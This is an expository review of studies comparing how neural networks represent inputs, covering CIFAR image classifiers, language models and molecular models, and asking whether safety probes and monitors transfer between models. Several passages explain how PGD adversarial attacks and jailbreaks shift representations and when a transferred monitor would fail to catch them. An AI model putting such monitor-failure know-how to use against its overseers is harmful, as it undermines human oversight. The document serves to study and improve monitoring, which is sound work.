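The main experiment used ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Kolling and colleagues trained three pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, which favours agreement about as strongly as any setup could.

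CKA on the 10,000 test images was 0.925, but an average of about 710 images scored below 0.85. The networks' predictions differed on most of these images, which were also more likely to be misclassified. Each network misclassified about 5% of the test images, or roughly 500, which is similar to the number of low-scoring images.

The link with predictions is partly to be expected. The output is a single linear step away from the layer that Kolling and colleagues measured, so two networks that classify an image differently will usually have placed it differently among the classes. The more useful finding is that the disagreement was concentrated in about 7% of the images, which cannot be seen from the overall figure. That figure would be 0.925 whether those 710 images averaged 0.80 and the other 9,290 averaged 0.935, or the 710 averaged 0.50 and the others averaged 0.957.

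The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a comparison set have a neighbour overlap of 0.05 between two models and the rest have 0.60. The mean is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.5945

Without the 1% of prompts on which the models disagree almost totally, the mean overlap would be 0.60. If overlaps vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess, but not an extreme one), the mean over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.006, so sampling noise would hide the disagreement on that 1%.

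Reporting the lowest percentiles alongside the mean would help, but only if the set contains enough relevant inputs. A random sample of 1,000 prompts includes about ten from a category that makes up 1% of traffic. With the same standard deviation, the mean for those ten has a standard error of 0.06, and using 200 prompts from that category would reduce it to 0.014. A researcher who cares about a rare category therefore has to collect prompts from it deliberately.

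Agreement also depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in place of ten, the same network designs reached much lower averages:

| Network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Mean score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Mean score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.925 | 77% | 0.733 |
| VGG-16 | 93% | 0.893 | 73% | 0.668 |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 0.915 | 79% | 0.792 |

These pairs also differ only in their starting weights. CIFAR-100 is harder and has fewer training examples per class, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these two factors. Either would be a concern for dangerous prompts, where the distinctions are fine and examples may be few.

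### Blurred, warped and attacked images

Kolling and colleagues suspected that networks agree on images that are likely under their training distribution and disagree on out-of-distribution ones. To test this, they altered 10% of the test images and left the other 90% alone, then scored every image within the mixed set. They tried three kinds of alteration:

- a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with those around it;
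- an elastic transformation, which warps the picture as if someone had printed it on rubber;
- an adversarial perturbation, which they computed against one of the two networks in each pair.

The adversarial images were made with projected gradient descent, the standard method. At each step, the attack computes the small change to the pixels that would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original if it has moved too far. After 100 steps, the attacked network's accuracy was close to zero.

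All three kinds of altered image scored lower than the untouched ones. This was also true for other proportions of altered images, for the other two network designs and for CIFAR-100. Kolling and colleagues present the scores as distributions and give no averages for the altered images, so the experiment is better evidence that altered images score lower than of how much lower they score.

The comparison is reasonably clean, since the same networks scored altered and unaltered images in the same set. But blurring removes information, so a blurred cat may be hard to tell from a dog, and two networks can classify an ambiguous image differently. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore come from the images being harder rather than unfamiliar.

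The other reason is in the formula, and is similar to the problem with isolated prompts in a sparse comparison set. Step 4 divides by the lengths of the two lists. If both networks place a badly blurred image near the centre of the data, with only small similarities to the other images, minor differences between the networks can dominate the score. Reporting the lengths of the lists along with the score would make such cases visible.

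The 2023 preprint is the version to cite for the image experiments. The journal version, *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2025), presents the score mainly as a tool for checking methods that remove bias from models. Its abstract covers tabular data and language embeddings but does not mention image classifiers or perturbed images.

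### An image attacked through one model

A blur affects both networks in a pair alike because it is not designed to fool either one. An adversarial image, like a jailbreak developed against a single model, targets only network A. In the ten-class example, suppose the attack moves a cat into A's clump of dogs but leaves it among B's cats. The score drops from about 1 to −0.11. This drop reflects that the attack worked on A and failed on B, and has little to do with how the two networks would treat an unusual image that was not designed to fool either.

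Two networks can also agree strongly on an adversarial image because the attack pushes it towards the same wrong class in both. The image's neighbours may then match well even though both networks are wrong. A high score on adversarial inputs therefore does not mean that a monitor would catch them. A low score can even be useful, because comparing the networks could flag a cat image that one network places among dogs and the other still places among cats.

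How far an attack carries over depends on how alike the models are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) defines two image models as similar if attacks made on one also fool the other. Across 69 designs, changing the starting weights or training settings altered this similarity less than changing the design did. The pairs in Kolling and colleagues' experiment differed only in starting weights, so attacks probably carried over between them better than they would between unrelated designs. Models with unrelated designs might therefore disagree more about an image altered to fool one of them, but Kolling and colleagues did not test such pairs.

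A fairer test of adversarial inputs in general would use three models. The researcher would build the attack on model C, then measure agreement between models A and B. Comparing that score with the agreement between C and A would separate the effect of being the attack's target from the effect of seeing a strange input.

An attacker with access to both models can make them disagree much more. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues showed this in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), an earlier paper from an overlapping group of researchers. They built images that one network represented almost exactly like a given photograph while the other represented them as differently as possible. The second network's activations for the photographs and the matching built images had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the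 two networks differed only in their starting weights. The search began from random pixels and did not require the result to look like a photograph, so it shows that such images exist, but not that they turn up in practice.

### What adversarial training does to similarity

Adversarial training is the usual defence against these attacks. At each training step, the trainer attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights so that it gives the right answer on the attacked image. The attack may change the image by at most a set limit, written ε. Models trained with a larger ε withstand larger changes but are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

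Adversarial training plausibly makes models more alike because it leaves fewer ways to solve the task. An ordinary classifier can rely on any pattern in the pixels that predicts the class, including faint ones that a tiny change would reverse, and separately trained networks may pick different faint patterns. Adversarial training makes those faint patterns useless. Haydn Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that robust models of quite different designs end up with very similar representations.

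Nanda and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of ResNet-18 networks, using images that a dataset would never contain. They started from random pixels and adjusted them until network A's activations were almost the same as for a chosen CIFAR-10 photograph. They then ran both images through network B. If B's activations for the two were also similar, both networks were insensitive to the same differences between the images. They summarised this over 1,000 photographs as the CKA between B's activations for the photographs and for the constructed images.

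| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary photographs | Similarity on constructed images | Same predicted class on constructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with standard training | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35% to 52% |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89% to 90% |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.51 | 14% to 56% |

The ranges arise because either network can serve as A. On ordinary photographs, the two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones. On the constructed images, the robust networks remain similar but the standard ones do not. Similarity on ordinary data was therefore a poor guide to similarity on strange data, and even ranked these two pairs in the wrong order.

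In the bottom row, a standard network and a robust one were much less alike, even on ordinary photographs, than two networks with the same kind of training. If something similar happens in language models, making a new version more robust to attack may make it harder to reuse the old version's probes. Adversarial training also did not help on the worst-case images from the previous section, where similarity between robust networks was 0.08 to 0.10.

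### Where robust models disagree

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, re-examined the claim by Jones and colleagues with more datasets and measures. They compared up to seven network designs at several levels of ε, using two global measures of similarity (CKA and one that rotates one model's activations onto the other's), a measure of topology, and the overlap between an input's 10 nearest neighbours in each model, calculated as intersection over union.

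For networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose as the networks became more robust. But on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap had a significant rank correlation with robustness. The claim that robust models are alike therefore depends partly on the data.

Unlike their representations, the networks' predictions became less similar as robustness increased, with the networks agreeing less often on the class of an ordinary image. Lower accuracy could explain part of this, since less accurate models have more ways to differ. ResNet-18, for example, fell from 70% to 53% on ImageNet between ε = 0 and ε = 3. But Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the maximum that differences in accuracy allowed. They also note that agreement rose relative to the possible range.

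They then asked whether the disagreements came from a minority of images that the networks represented differently, much as Kolling's result would suggest. For each pair of the most robust ImageNet networks, they split the images into those on which the two networks' predictions agreed and those on which they differed. All three non-local measures showed higher similarity on the images where the predictions differed. Neighbour overlap was lower on those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

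The sizes of the two groups may explain some of this. Klabunde and colleagues scored each group separately, and CKA has a higher chance level when there are fewer inputs. If the disagreeing group was smaller, its size alone would raise its CKA. Searching for neighbours within a smaller group would also raise its neighbour overlap, so the true shortfall in overlap would be larger than the measured one. Calibrated scores, or two groups of equal size, would show whether group size affected the results.

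The result still seems to conflict with Kolling's finding that low-scoring images were the ones on which predictions differed. The number of classes may explain much of the difference. With ten broad classes, two networks that disagree about an image have usually given it different neighbours. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and two networks can give a photograph of a terrier nearly the same neighbours but classify it as different breeds. Kolling's networks also had standard training, whereas Klabunde's had the strongest adversarial training in the study.

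Dangerous prompts are probably more like the terriers, because they can closely resemble harmless ones. Neighbour overlap could then be almost as high on prompts where a transferred monitor fails as on prompts where it works, so it would give little warning of failure.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the classification layer, the last step, which turns activations into a class. They replaced this layer in the robust networks with a new linear layer trained on the ImageNet training images, then compared predictions again. The new layers agreed with each other more than the original ones had, and more than the classifiers of standard networks did, except in pairs that involved ResNet-18. Agreement rose even though the new layers were less accurate, which would normally lower it.

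A linear layer of this kind is a probe, so the result is partly encouraging: probes trained separately on networks with similar representations made similar predictions. But Klabunde and colleagues trained each probe on its own network with a full set of labels. They did not test whether a probe could be moved from one network to another, which would save a safety team work. They recommend treating similarity scores as exploratory and checking any conclusion by other means.

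### From small image classifiers to language models

The point about averages also applies to language models, because it concerns measurement and doesn't depend on the kind of model. The image experiments also show that even two networks with the same design and trained on the same data can agree closely on ordinary inputs and much less on altered ones. A claim that language models are exempt from this would need measurements to support it.

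The size of the effect in CIFAR-10 networks does not carry over to language models. A CIFAR-10 network learns from 50,000 small pictures, and its last layer is organised around ten possible answers. A language model learns from a large part of the public internet, and researchers usually read its activations from layers further from the output. Its training data also includes misspelt, garbled and badly translated text, so the textual equivalent of a blurred photograph may not be out of distribution.

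Attacks on images also differ from attacks on text. An attacker can change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. With ε = 3 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an evenly spread change would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to add, remove or replace whole tokens, and many jailbreaks change the apparent subject of a prompt, for instance by wrapping a request in a story. The story will affect how any model represents the prompt. Two language models might therefore shift a jailbroken prompt in the same direction, whereas two image networks would disagree about an invisibly altered photograph. Text attacks optimised with one model's gradients, which often look like gibberish, are closer to image attacks.

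The image experiments are least useful for understanding plainly worded dangerous questions, which are neither degraded nor adversarial. The closest result is that robust ImageNet networks had almost identical neighbours but gave different answers.

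## Rare sentences and hard problems in language models

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to say in advance which sentences are unusual for them. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) instead scored individual sentences by how closely a pool of language models agreed on them, then looked for traits shared by the high-scoring sentences and traits shared by the low-scoring ones.

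### One space for many models

Kolling's score for a single image compares two models and depends on the other images in the set. Saha and colleagues wanted a score that covers a whole pool of models and, after an initial fitting stage, depends only on the input. They treat two models as equivalent if a rotation or reflection turns one model's activations into the other's, because neither operation changes the distances or angles between a model's activations.

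1. Run the same n sentences through every model. Each model i gives a table X_i with one row per sentence. Add zeros to the shorter vectors until all are as long as those of the widest model.
2. Average the tables to get a first template, M.
3. For each model, find the rotation R that brings its table closest to the template, which means the R that minimises ‖X_i R − M‖. A standard matrix factorisation gives the exact answer.
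4. Average the rotated tables to get a new template. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the template hardly changes.
5. Freeze the rotations. Run held-out sentences through the models and rotate the results in the same way.
6. For each held-out sentence, take the cosine of the angle between its rotated vectors in every pair of models, and average the cosines.

Suppose two models represent sentences in two dimensions, so that each sentence is a direction on a circle. Model A places four sentences at 0°, 40°, 100° and 200°, and model B places them at 90°, 130°, 250° and 290°. Fitting the rotation on the first two sentences turns B back by 90°, which makes those two match exactly. The third sentence is then at 100° in A and 160° in B, so it scores cos 60°, or 0.5. The fourth is at 200° in both and scores 1.

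The main language pool contained twelve models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. To check the fit, Saha and colleagues took each of 300 held-out sentences in one model and looked for the closest rotated vector in another. It belonged to the same sentence 55% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% by chance. This is a coarse test, however, because the other 299 sentences were mostly on unrelated subjects, and neighbour overlap is easy to achieve in a sparse comparison set for the same reason.

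### Which sentences divide the models

The sentences came from a set that Greta Tuckute and colleagues built for a study of the brain's language network. Of its 1,500 six-word sentences, 1,000 are a varied sample from sources such as news, websites and speech. The other 500 were selected by a model that predicted they would produce unusually strong or weak brain responses, so the set contains more odd sentences than ordinary text does.

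The models agreed most on plain descriptions of everyday scenes, such as someone entering a living room or sitting in a chair. They agreed least on technical and biomedical statements, sentence fragments, and web page junk, such as text written for search engines.

Saha and colleagues then computed partial correlations between agreement and several properties of the sentences. Each partial correlation measures how strongly one property is related to agreement after controlling for the others.

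| Property of the sentence | Partial correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| Log-probability (how predictable the wording is) | 0.19 |
| Refers to people's thoughts or intentions | 0.15 |
| Easy to picture | 0.14 |
| Refers to places | 0.09 |
| Common, in general or in conversation | about 0.04 |
| Pleasant | about 0 |
| Exciting | −0.09 |
| Plausible | −0.13 |

Predictability has the strongest link, but it is weak. Its correlation of 0.19 accounts for under 4% (0.19²) of the variation that the other properties leave unexplained. With 300 sentences, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.19 is clearly above zero but 0.04 is not. The published error bars show how much the result varied between four pools of models tested on the same sentences, so they can't replace this standard error.

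Rarity may still matter despite the low figure for frequency. The frequency scores are people's impressions of how common a sentence is, not counts from a body of text. A sentence full of rare words also tends to have a low log-probability, so controlling for predictability removes much of the effect that rarity might have. Saha and colleagues say this overlap probably explains why frequency seems to matter when considered alone.

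Different pools of language models agreed moderately well on which sentences were divisive, and agreed better when the pools had similar members or sizes. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the sentence, not only on the two models being compared. An engineer could use several older models to make a first guess at which prompts a new model will represent differently. Scores from pools of untrained models correlated only weakly with scores from trained ones, so the pattern comes mostly from training.

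### Limits of the rotation score

The technical sentences may have scored low partly because the rotations fitted them badly. The widest models in the pool have vectors of 5,120 numbers, but the sentence set leaves at most 1,200 sentences for fitting. These sentences can determine a rotation in at most 1,200 of the 5,120 directions, and the rotation is arbitrary in the rest. A technical sentence whose vector lies partly in those other directions will get a low score even if the models represent it in the same way.

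A check on images makes this concern more serious. When Saha and colleagues left every bird out of the fitting images, the scores for birds were largely uncorrelated with those from a normal fit, but when they fitted on birds alone, the two were highly correlated. They conclude that the method does not generalise reliably to inputs far outside the fitting data. Scoring jailbreaks this way would therefore require including jailbreaks in the fitting set.

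The score also measures position, which differs from neighbour overlap. Suppose two models arrange 50 biomedical sentences identically among themselves, but after rotation the whole group in one model lies 60° from the group in the other. Each sentence then scores only 0.5, although its nearest neighbours may be the same in both models.

The study did not examine dangerous requests, but models may also disagree about technical questions on pathogens or explosives, since these use the same kind of vocabulary as the low-scoring sentences. Agreement may be higher on longer prompts, because a six-word sentence gives little context for a technical term. The word "centrifuge" is not surprising in a prompt of several paragraphs about cell cultures. Models larger than 14 billion parameters may also represent specialist text more consistently.

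### Rare words and rare continuations

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, introduced earlier for its results on centring, tests frequency more directly. It measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of common English words with known frequencies overlapped between language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search. Overlap was higher for more frequent words.

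They explain this with a statistical model in which an activation combines a signal that all models share, a bias specific to each model, and noise from limited training data. The noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the activation for a word 100 times rarer than another would have ten times as much noise.

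This result doesn't contradict the 0.04 from Saha and colleagues. The sentence test measures the effect of frequency that remains after controlling for predictability. The word test measures the whole effect, because a single word has no surrounding text to make it predictable. The whole effect matters more to a safety team, since rare prompts also tend to be unpredictable.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in models' predictions. They used Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with five copies of each size that differed only in random seed, and compared the copies' next-token probabilities at 4,662 positions in ordinary text. The copies' predictions were similar at the end of training when the next token was frequent, but further apart than before training when it was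 infrequent.

Before training, the copies agree because they all give nearly equal probability to every token. They grow more alike as they learn overall token frequencies, then diverge sharply as they start to use context. The larger models slowly converge again, but the smallest never do. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the gap between frequent and rare tokens may be smaller in deployed models.

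Predictability had a narrower effect here than in the sentence study. The copies agreed strongly on the most predictable tokens, but agreement was about the same for tokens with a surprisal of one bit (a probability of one half) and those above eight bits (below 1 in 256). Frequency in this experiment refers to the next token, not the preceding text. The experiment therefore shows that models differ in when they predict a rare word, which is only indirect evidence about how they represent a prompt that contains one.

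### Problems that models fail

The results so far suggest that models agree most on familiar material. But Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that models are more alike on difficult problems, those that most of them get wrong.

They gave 800 problems to 14 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, drawn from eight families, and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before it began to answer. The problems came in equal numbers from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). A problem counted as hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did, which gave 201 hard and 224 easy problems.

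Mean CKA over the 91 pairs of models was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. Neighbour overlap, which matters more here, was 0.645 and 0.584 respectively. The main text gives the length of each neighbour list as five and an appendix gives it as ten, so the difference in overlap amounts to 0.3 or 0.6 of a neighbour. Two models of about 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap in CKA between hard and easy problems.

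The result varied by subject:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

The unweighted average of these four gaps is 0.020, compared with 0.067 for the pooled problems. The pooled gap may come largely from the mix of subjects in each group. For example, if the hard group has a more varied mix, the large differences between subjects can dominate CKA and raise it, even if the models agree no better within any subject.

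CKA can also be high by chance, especially when there are few problems. Two unrelated models with vectors 3,000 numbers long that use every direction equally would score about 0.94 on 200 problems and about 0.79 on 800. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but Usama and Chang do not report it. In the pooled data, the hard and easy groups are almost the same size, so size alone would not create the gap between them. Within a single benchmark, the two groups could differ a lot in size, which would raise the smaller group's score.

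Group size does not explain all of the evidence. In a repeat with four base models (models without instruction tuning), CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. A size effect would have given the smaller group the higher score, but its score was lower. Neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to group size, showed the same pattern, including the reversal for mathematics.

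Usama and Chang suggest that when models cannot solve a problem, they spread their attention more evenly over its words, so different models end up with a similar blend of them all. In six models, attention was more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude. Prompt length could also explain these correlations, because longer prompts have more tokens to spread attention over.

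The paper's other main finding is that CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. If this holds, how well a safety probe transfers depends heavily on which layer it reads from. But the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a different comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

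A probe for correctness trained on one model was right 66% of the time when tested on another. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so high similarity led to little useful transfer in this case.

### Predictability and difficulty

One study measures how predictable an input's wording is, and the other measures whether models can work out the answer. A question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has ordinary wording, but many models may repeat the popular misconception. A biomedical statement can have very unpredictable wording without posing a problem to solve. So models could agree more both on predictable sentences and on questions they answer wrongly.

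The scores differ too. Saha and colleagues fit rotations on some sentences, then score the position of one other sentence across a pool of models. Usama and Chang compute CKA and neighbour overlap within a group of problems, so their result depends on which problems are grouped together.

Saha and colleagues found that image models agreed more on images that more classifiers labelled the same way. However, Usama and Chang found that CKA between two language models was higher on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they matched (0.906). Image classifiers' activations are organised around their labels, which could account for the difference, but nobody has tested the two explanations on the same inputs.

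A direct test would use one set of prompts and record the log-probability of each prompt and the number of models that solve it. Within a single subject, the researcher would then sort the prompts into four groups by predictability and difficulty, and compare the groups' neighbour overlap. Dangerous technical questions could be both unpredictable and hard, and the two studies' findings imply opposite levels of agreement for such prompts. High agreement on them could also reflect collapse, in which models place inputs similarly because they all represent little about them.

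### What untrained models share

Usama and Chang also compared untrained models with random weights. These were more alike than the trained models, with a mean CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435. They conclude that transformers start out similar because of their shared design and that training makes them less alike.

Shared wording may explain much of the similarity. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its activation at the last token is roughly a random mixture of all the tokens in the prompt. Two prompts that share many words will produce similar mixtures in any untrained transformer. Word overlap alone could therefore give untrained models the same neighbours, even if they represent no meaning.

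The CKA score at the embedding layer, where each token enters the network, is 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but Gröger and colleagues showed that even unrelated vectors normally have a CKA above zero. If every prompt ended with the same token, that token's vector at the embedding layer would be the same for all 800 problems, and subtracting the average would leave only zeros. That would explain a score of exactly zero, and all the differences between prompts would then come from words mixed in by later layers.

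Any study that measures neighbour overlap between trained models on harmful prompts should also report the overlap between untrained copies on the same prompts. Jailbreaks made from one template share most of their words, so even untrained models might agree closely on which of them are neighbours. If two trained models have an overlap of 0.6 and their untrained copies also score 0.6, the result is little evidence that the trained models recognise the same kinds of harm.

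### Languages with little text

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models that had each learned a single language. The English model read a sentence in English and the other model read its translation, which removed most of the shared wording. As a control, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues shuffled the translations once so that each English sentence was paired with the wrong translation.

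The table shows CKA with the English model at the middle layer for four languages with relatively little text available. The last column rescales each score so that the shuffled value becomes zero.

| Language | Matched | Shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

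The models clearly share more than word overlap. At the last layer, the gaps between matched and shuffled scores were in the same range as those for French and Chinese. Amharic looks as well aligned as the others on the raw score, but it ranks last after rescaling because its shuffled score is high.

Each of these four models was trained on about as much text as the English model, after adjusting for how much information each language carries per byte, so they don't show what happens when training data is scarce. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes per language. Similarity rose with each increase in data, but the models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes were also larger.

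A prompt can also be rare because it is in a language, such as Amharic, that two multilingual models both saw little of in training. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) examined how nine models represent 30 languages internally. In most layers, sentences in languages with less training data had more similar vectors, which made them harder to tell apart. As with isolated prompts in a sparse comparison set, nearly equal distances between sentences are a reason to expect two models to share fewer nearest neighbours. However, the study compared languages within each model and did not measure agreement between models.

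Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, compared models with one another using their answers instead of their activations. Eight Gemma and Qwen models answered the same 13,844 multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this. With four options, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81% of questions by chance, and two that are each 40% accurate would agree on 28%.

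After the correction, models still agreed more in languages with more available text. The correlation between their agreement and the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in a language was 0.92. This may be partly because models guess more in languages they know poorly, and independent guesses match no more often than chance. Most models also agreed more with themselves across languages than with other models in the same language.

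These results matter for safety because a request in a rare language can be dangerous even if its content is common. To detect such a request in a new model, a probe trained on English prompts would have to work across both models and languages. The answer data suggest that models differ more in rare languages, but do not show whether a probe would fail.

### Rare people, places and facts

Rare entities, such as an obscure chemist or a little-known compound, are another kind of unusual input. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them with niche expertise, rare languages and poorly documented history. It reports that models perform worse as information becomes rarer, though not at a steady rate, and that they often give fluent but false answers instead of expressing doubt.

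Accuracy alone does not show whether models agree on neighbours. Two models might both invent a biography for the chemist and still place her name near other chemists' names, which could be enough for a filter that looks for chemistry. They might instead place her near people with similar names, and agree or disagree depending on how each model splits the name into tokens. Few studies appear to compare models' neighbours for rare entities directly, and the word-frequency result above is the closest substitute.

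## Scientific models on unfamiliar molecules

The most direct comparison of how the same models treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs comes from chemistry. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins on several collections of structures, including one that resembled most of the models' training data and one that did not. On the unfamiliar structures, the models agreed less about which structures were close neighbours but more about the overall arrangement. They attribute this to collapse, meaning that the models place unfamiliar inputs alike because they all represent little about them.

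### The models and the two collections

Of the 59 models, 34 take as input the element and position of every atom in a structure. Most of these are interatomic potentials, which predict the structure's energy and the force on each atom. Chemists use them in place of density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate but slow. The others take proteins or molecules written as text (ethanol is CCO in the common SMILES notation), and a few are general-purpose language models.

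The familiar collection was OMat24, which holds more than 118 million inorganic materials. The unfamiliar one was OMol25, which holds more than 100 million molecular structures, including organic molecules, biomolecules, electrolytes and metal compounds. Edamadaka and colleagues took 50,000 structures from each, recorded the vectors from each model's last hidden layer and averaged them over the atoms.

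The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" fit only roughly. Edamadaka and colleagues write that most of the models that read atomic positions trained on OMat24, but their table lists it for 15 of the 34. Another 15 trained on other collections of inorganic materials. Five models had trained on the "unfamiliar" kind of molecule, the two UMA models on OMol25 and three versions of a model called MACE-OFF on other organic molecules.

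The paper's evidence that OMol25 is unfamiliar is that its molecules lie well outside the cluster of OMat24 materials in several models' activations. One Orb V3 model also made larger energy errors on the molecules. Some of that error may come from the labels, because the two collections used different versions of DFT, which give different energies for the same structure.

### Three measures of agreement

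The main score, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), comes from Huh and colleagues and combines neighbour overlap with CKA:

1. In each model, compute the similarity of every pair of inputs and subtract the average.
2. Keep a pair (i, j) only if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models.
3. For each pair kept, multiply its similarity in model A by its similarity in model B, and add up the products.
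4. Divide by the score's largest possible value, which comes from comparing each model with itself.

If all near neighbours were equally similar, CKNNA would equal the mutual kNN score. Edamadaka and colleagues used k = 25, so only the nearest 0.05% of the 50,000 structures counted as neighbours. In the original picture-and-caption experiment, the nearest 1% counted as neighbours.

Like CKA, distance correlation (dCor) is a global measure that depends on the distances between all pairs of inputs. It takes each model's table of distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average, and correlates the two tables.

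Information imbalance asks how well one model's nearest neighbours predict another's. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank in B, where rank 1 is the nearest. With N inputs,

Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

The result is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also very near in B, and about 1 if the models are unrelated. Δ(A→B) and Δ(B→A) can differ. Suppose A records a molecule's size and elements but B records only its size. Molecules close together in A then have similar sizes, so they are close in B too and Δ(A→B) is small. Molecules close together in B may contain quite different elements, so Δ(B→A) is larger. CKNNA and dCor can't show which of two models records more.

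### Less agreement nearby, more overall

On the OMat24 materials, models that predicted energies poorly had little in common, while better models were more similar to the best one, UMA Medium. On the OMol25 molecules, almost all pairs of models had a low information imbalance in both directions, which Edamadaka and colleagues take to mean that the models hold nearly identical information. Distance correlation was higher than on the materials, but CKNNA was lower. In the text, they give the direction of these differences but no averages, so the experiment is better evidence that a split exists than of its size.

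The measures can diverge because information imbalance penalises low-ranked neighbours much less than CKNNA does. If A's nearest neighbour typically ranks 500th in B, information imbalance is 2 × 500/50,000 = 0.02, which looks like almost perfect agreement. CKNNA counts only the first 25 neighbours, so a neighbour ranked 500th adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two models, A and B, sort the 50,000 molecules into the same 100 groups of 500 but arrange the molecules within each group in unrelated ways. A molecule's nearest neighbour in A has an average rank of about 250 in B, so the information imbalance is 0.01. This would put the pair in the "identical information" corner of a plot, even though a molecule's 25 nearest neighbours in A and its 25 nearest in B have only about 5% (25/499) of their members in common.

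Coarse groups could therefore produce the whole pattern. The groups might reflect something crude, such as the number of atoms, or real chemistry, such as the difference between a metal compound and a piece of protein. Information imbalance cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the models only with each other, not with any chemical property.

The paper's estimates of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe a set of activations, are also some evidence against collapse. The estimate was about 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25, and about 5 for QM9, a collection of very small organic molecules. If the models kept only a few crude features of the OMol25 molecules, we would expect a lower estimate for them than for the OMat24 materials. The extra dimensions could still be noise particular to each model, which would also explain the low CKNNA. So collapse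 is a plausible explanation for the split, but the similarity scores alone do not establish it.

Edamadaka and colleagues also treat QM9 as unfamiliar, but models with lower energy errors on it had a higher distance correlation with the best model, which suggests that the agreement partly reflected knowledge. They used distance correlation, a global measure, because the near neighbours of unfamiliar inputs may not be meaningful. A safety team that relies on neighbour agreement for strange prompts would face the same doubt.

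### Training data on familiar inputs, architecture on unfamiliar ones

On the OMat24 materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more similar to EqV2 models trained on OMat24, which have a different architecture, than to eSEN models trained on another dataset, MPTrj. On the OMol25 molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead.

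A likely reason is that training determines how a network handles inputs like those it has seen but constrains its response to other inputs less. Its response to those other inputs then depends more on its design, such as whether its activations change when the structure is rotated. This explanation fits the similarity between untrained language models described above.

*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that a model's activations on familiar inputs still strongly reflected its original training after further training on new data.

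The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from one collection, OMol25. On QM9, Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with the same training data almost always carried the same information, while models with different training data often carried unrelated information. They associate this pattern with familiar inputs, even though QM9 is unfamiliar to the materials models. Comparing each model with an untrained copy, as suggested earlier for prompts, would show how much of the OMol25 arrangement comes from the model's design alone.

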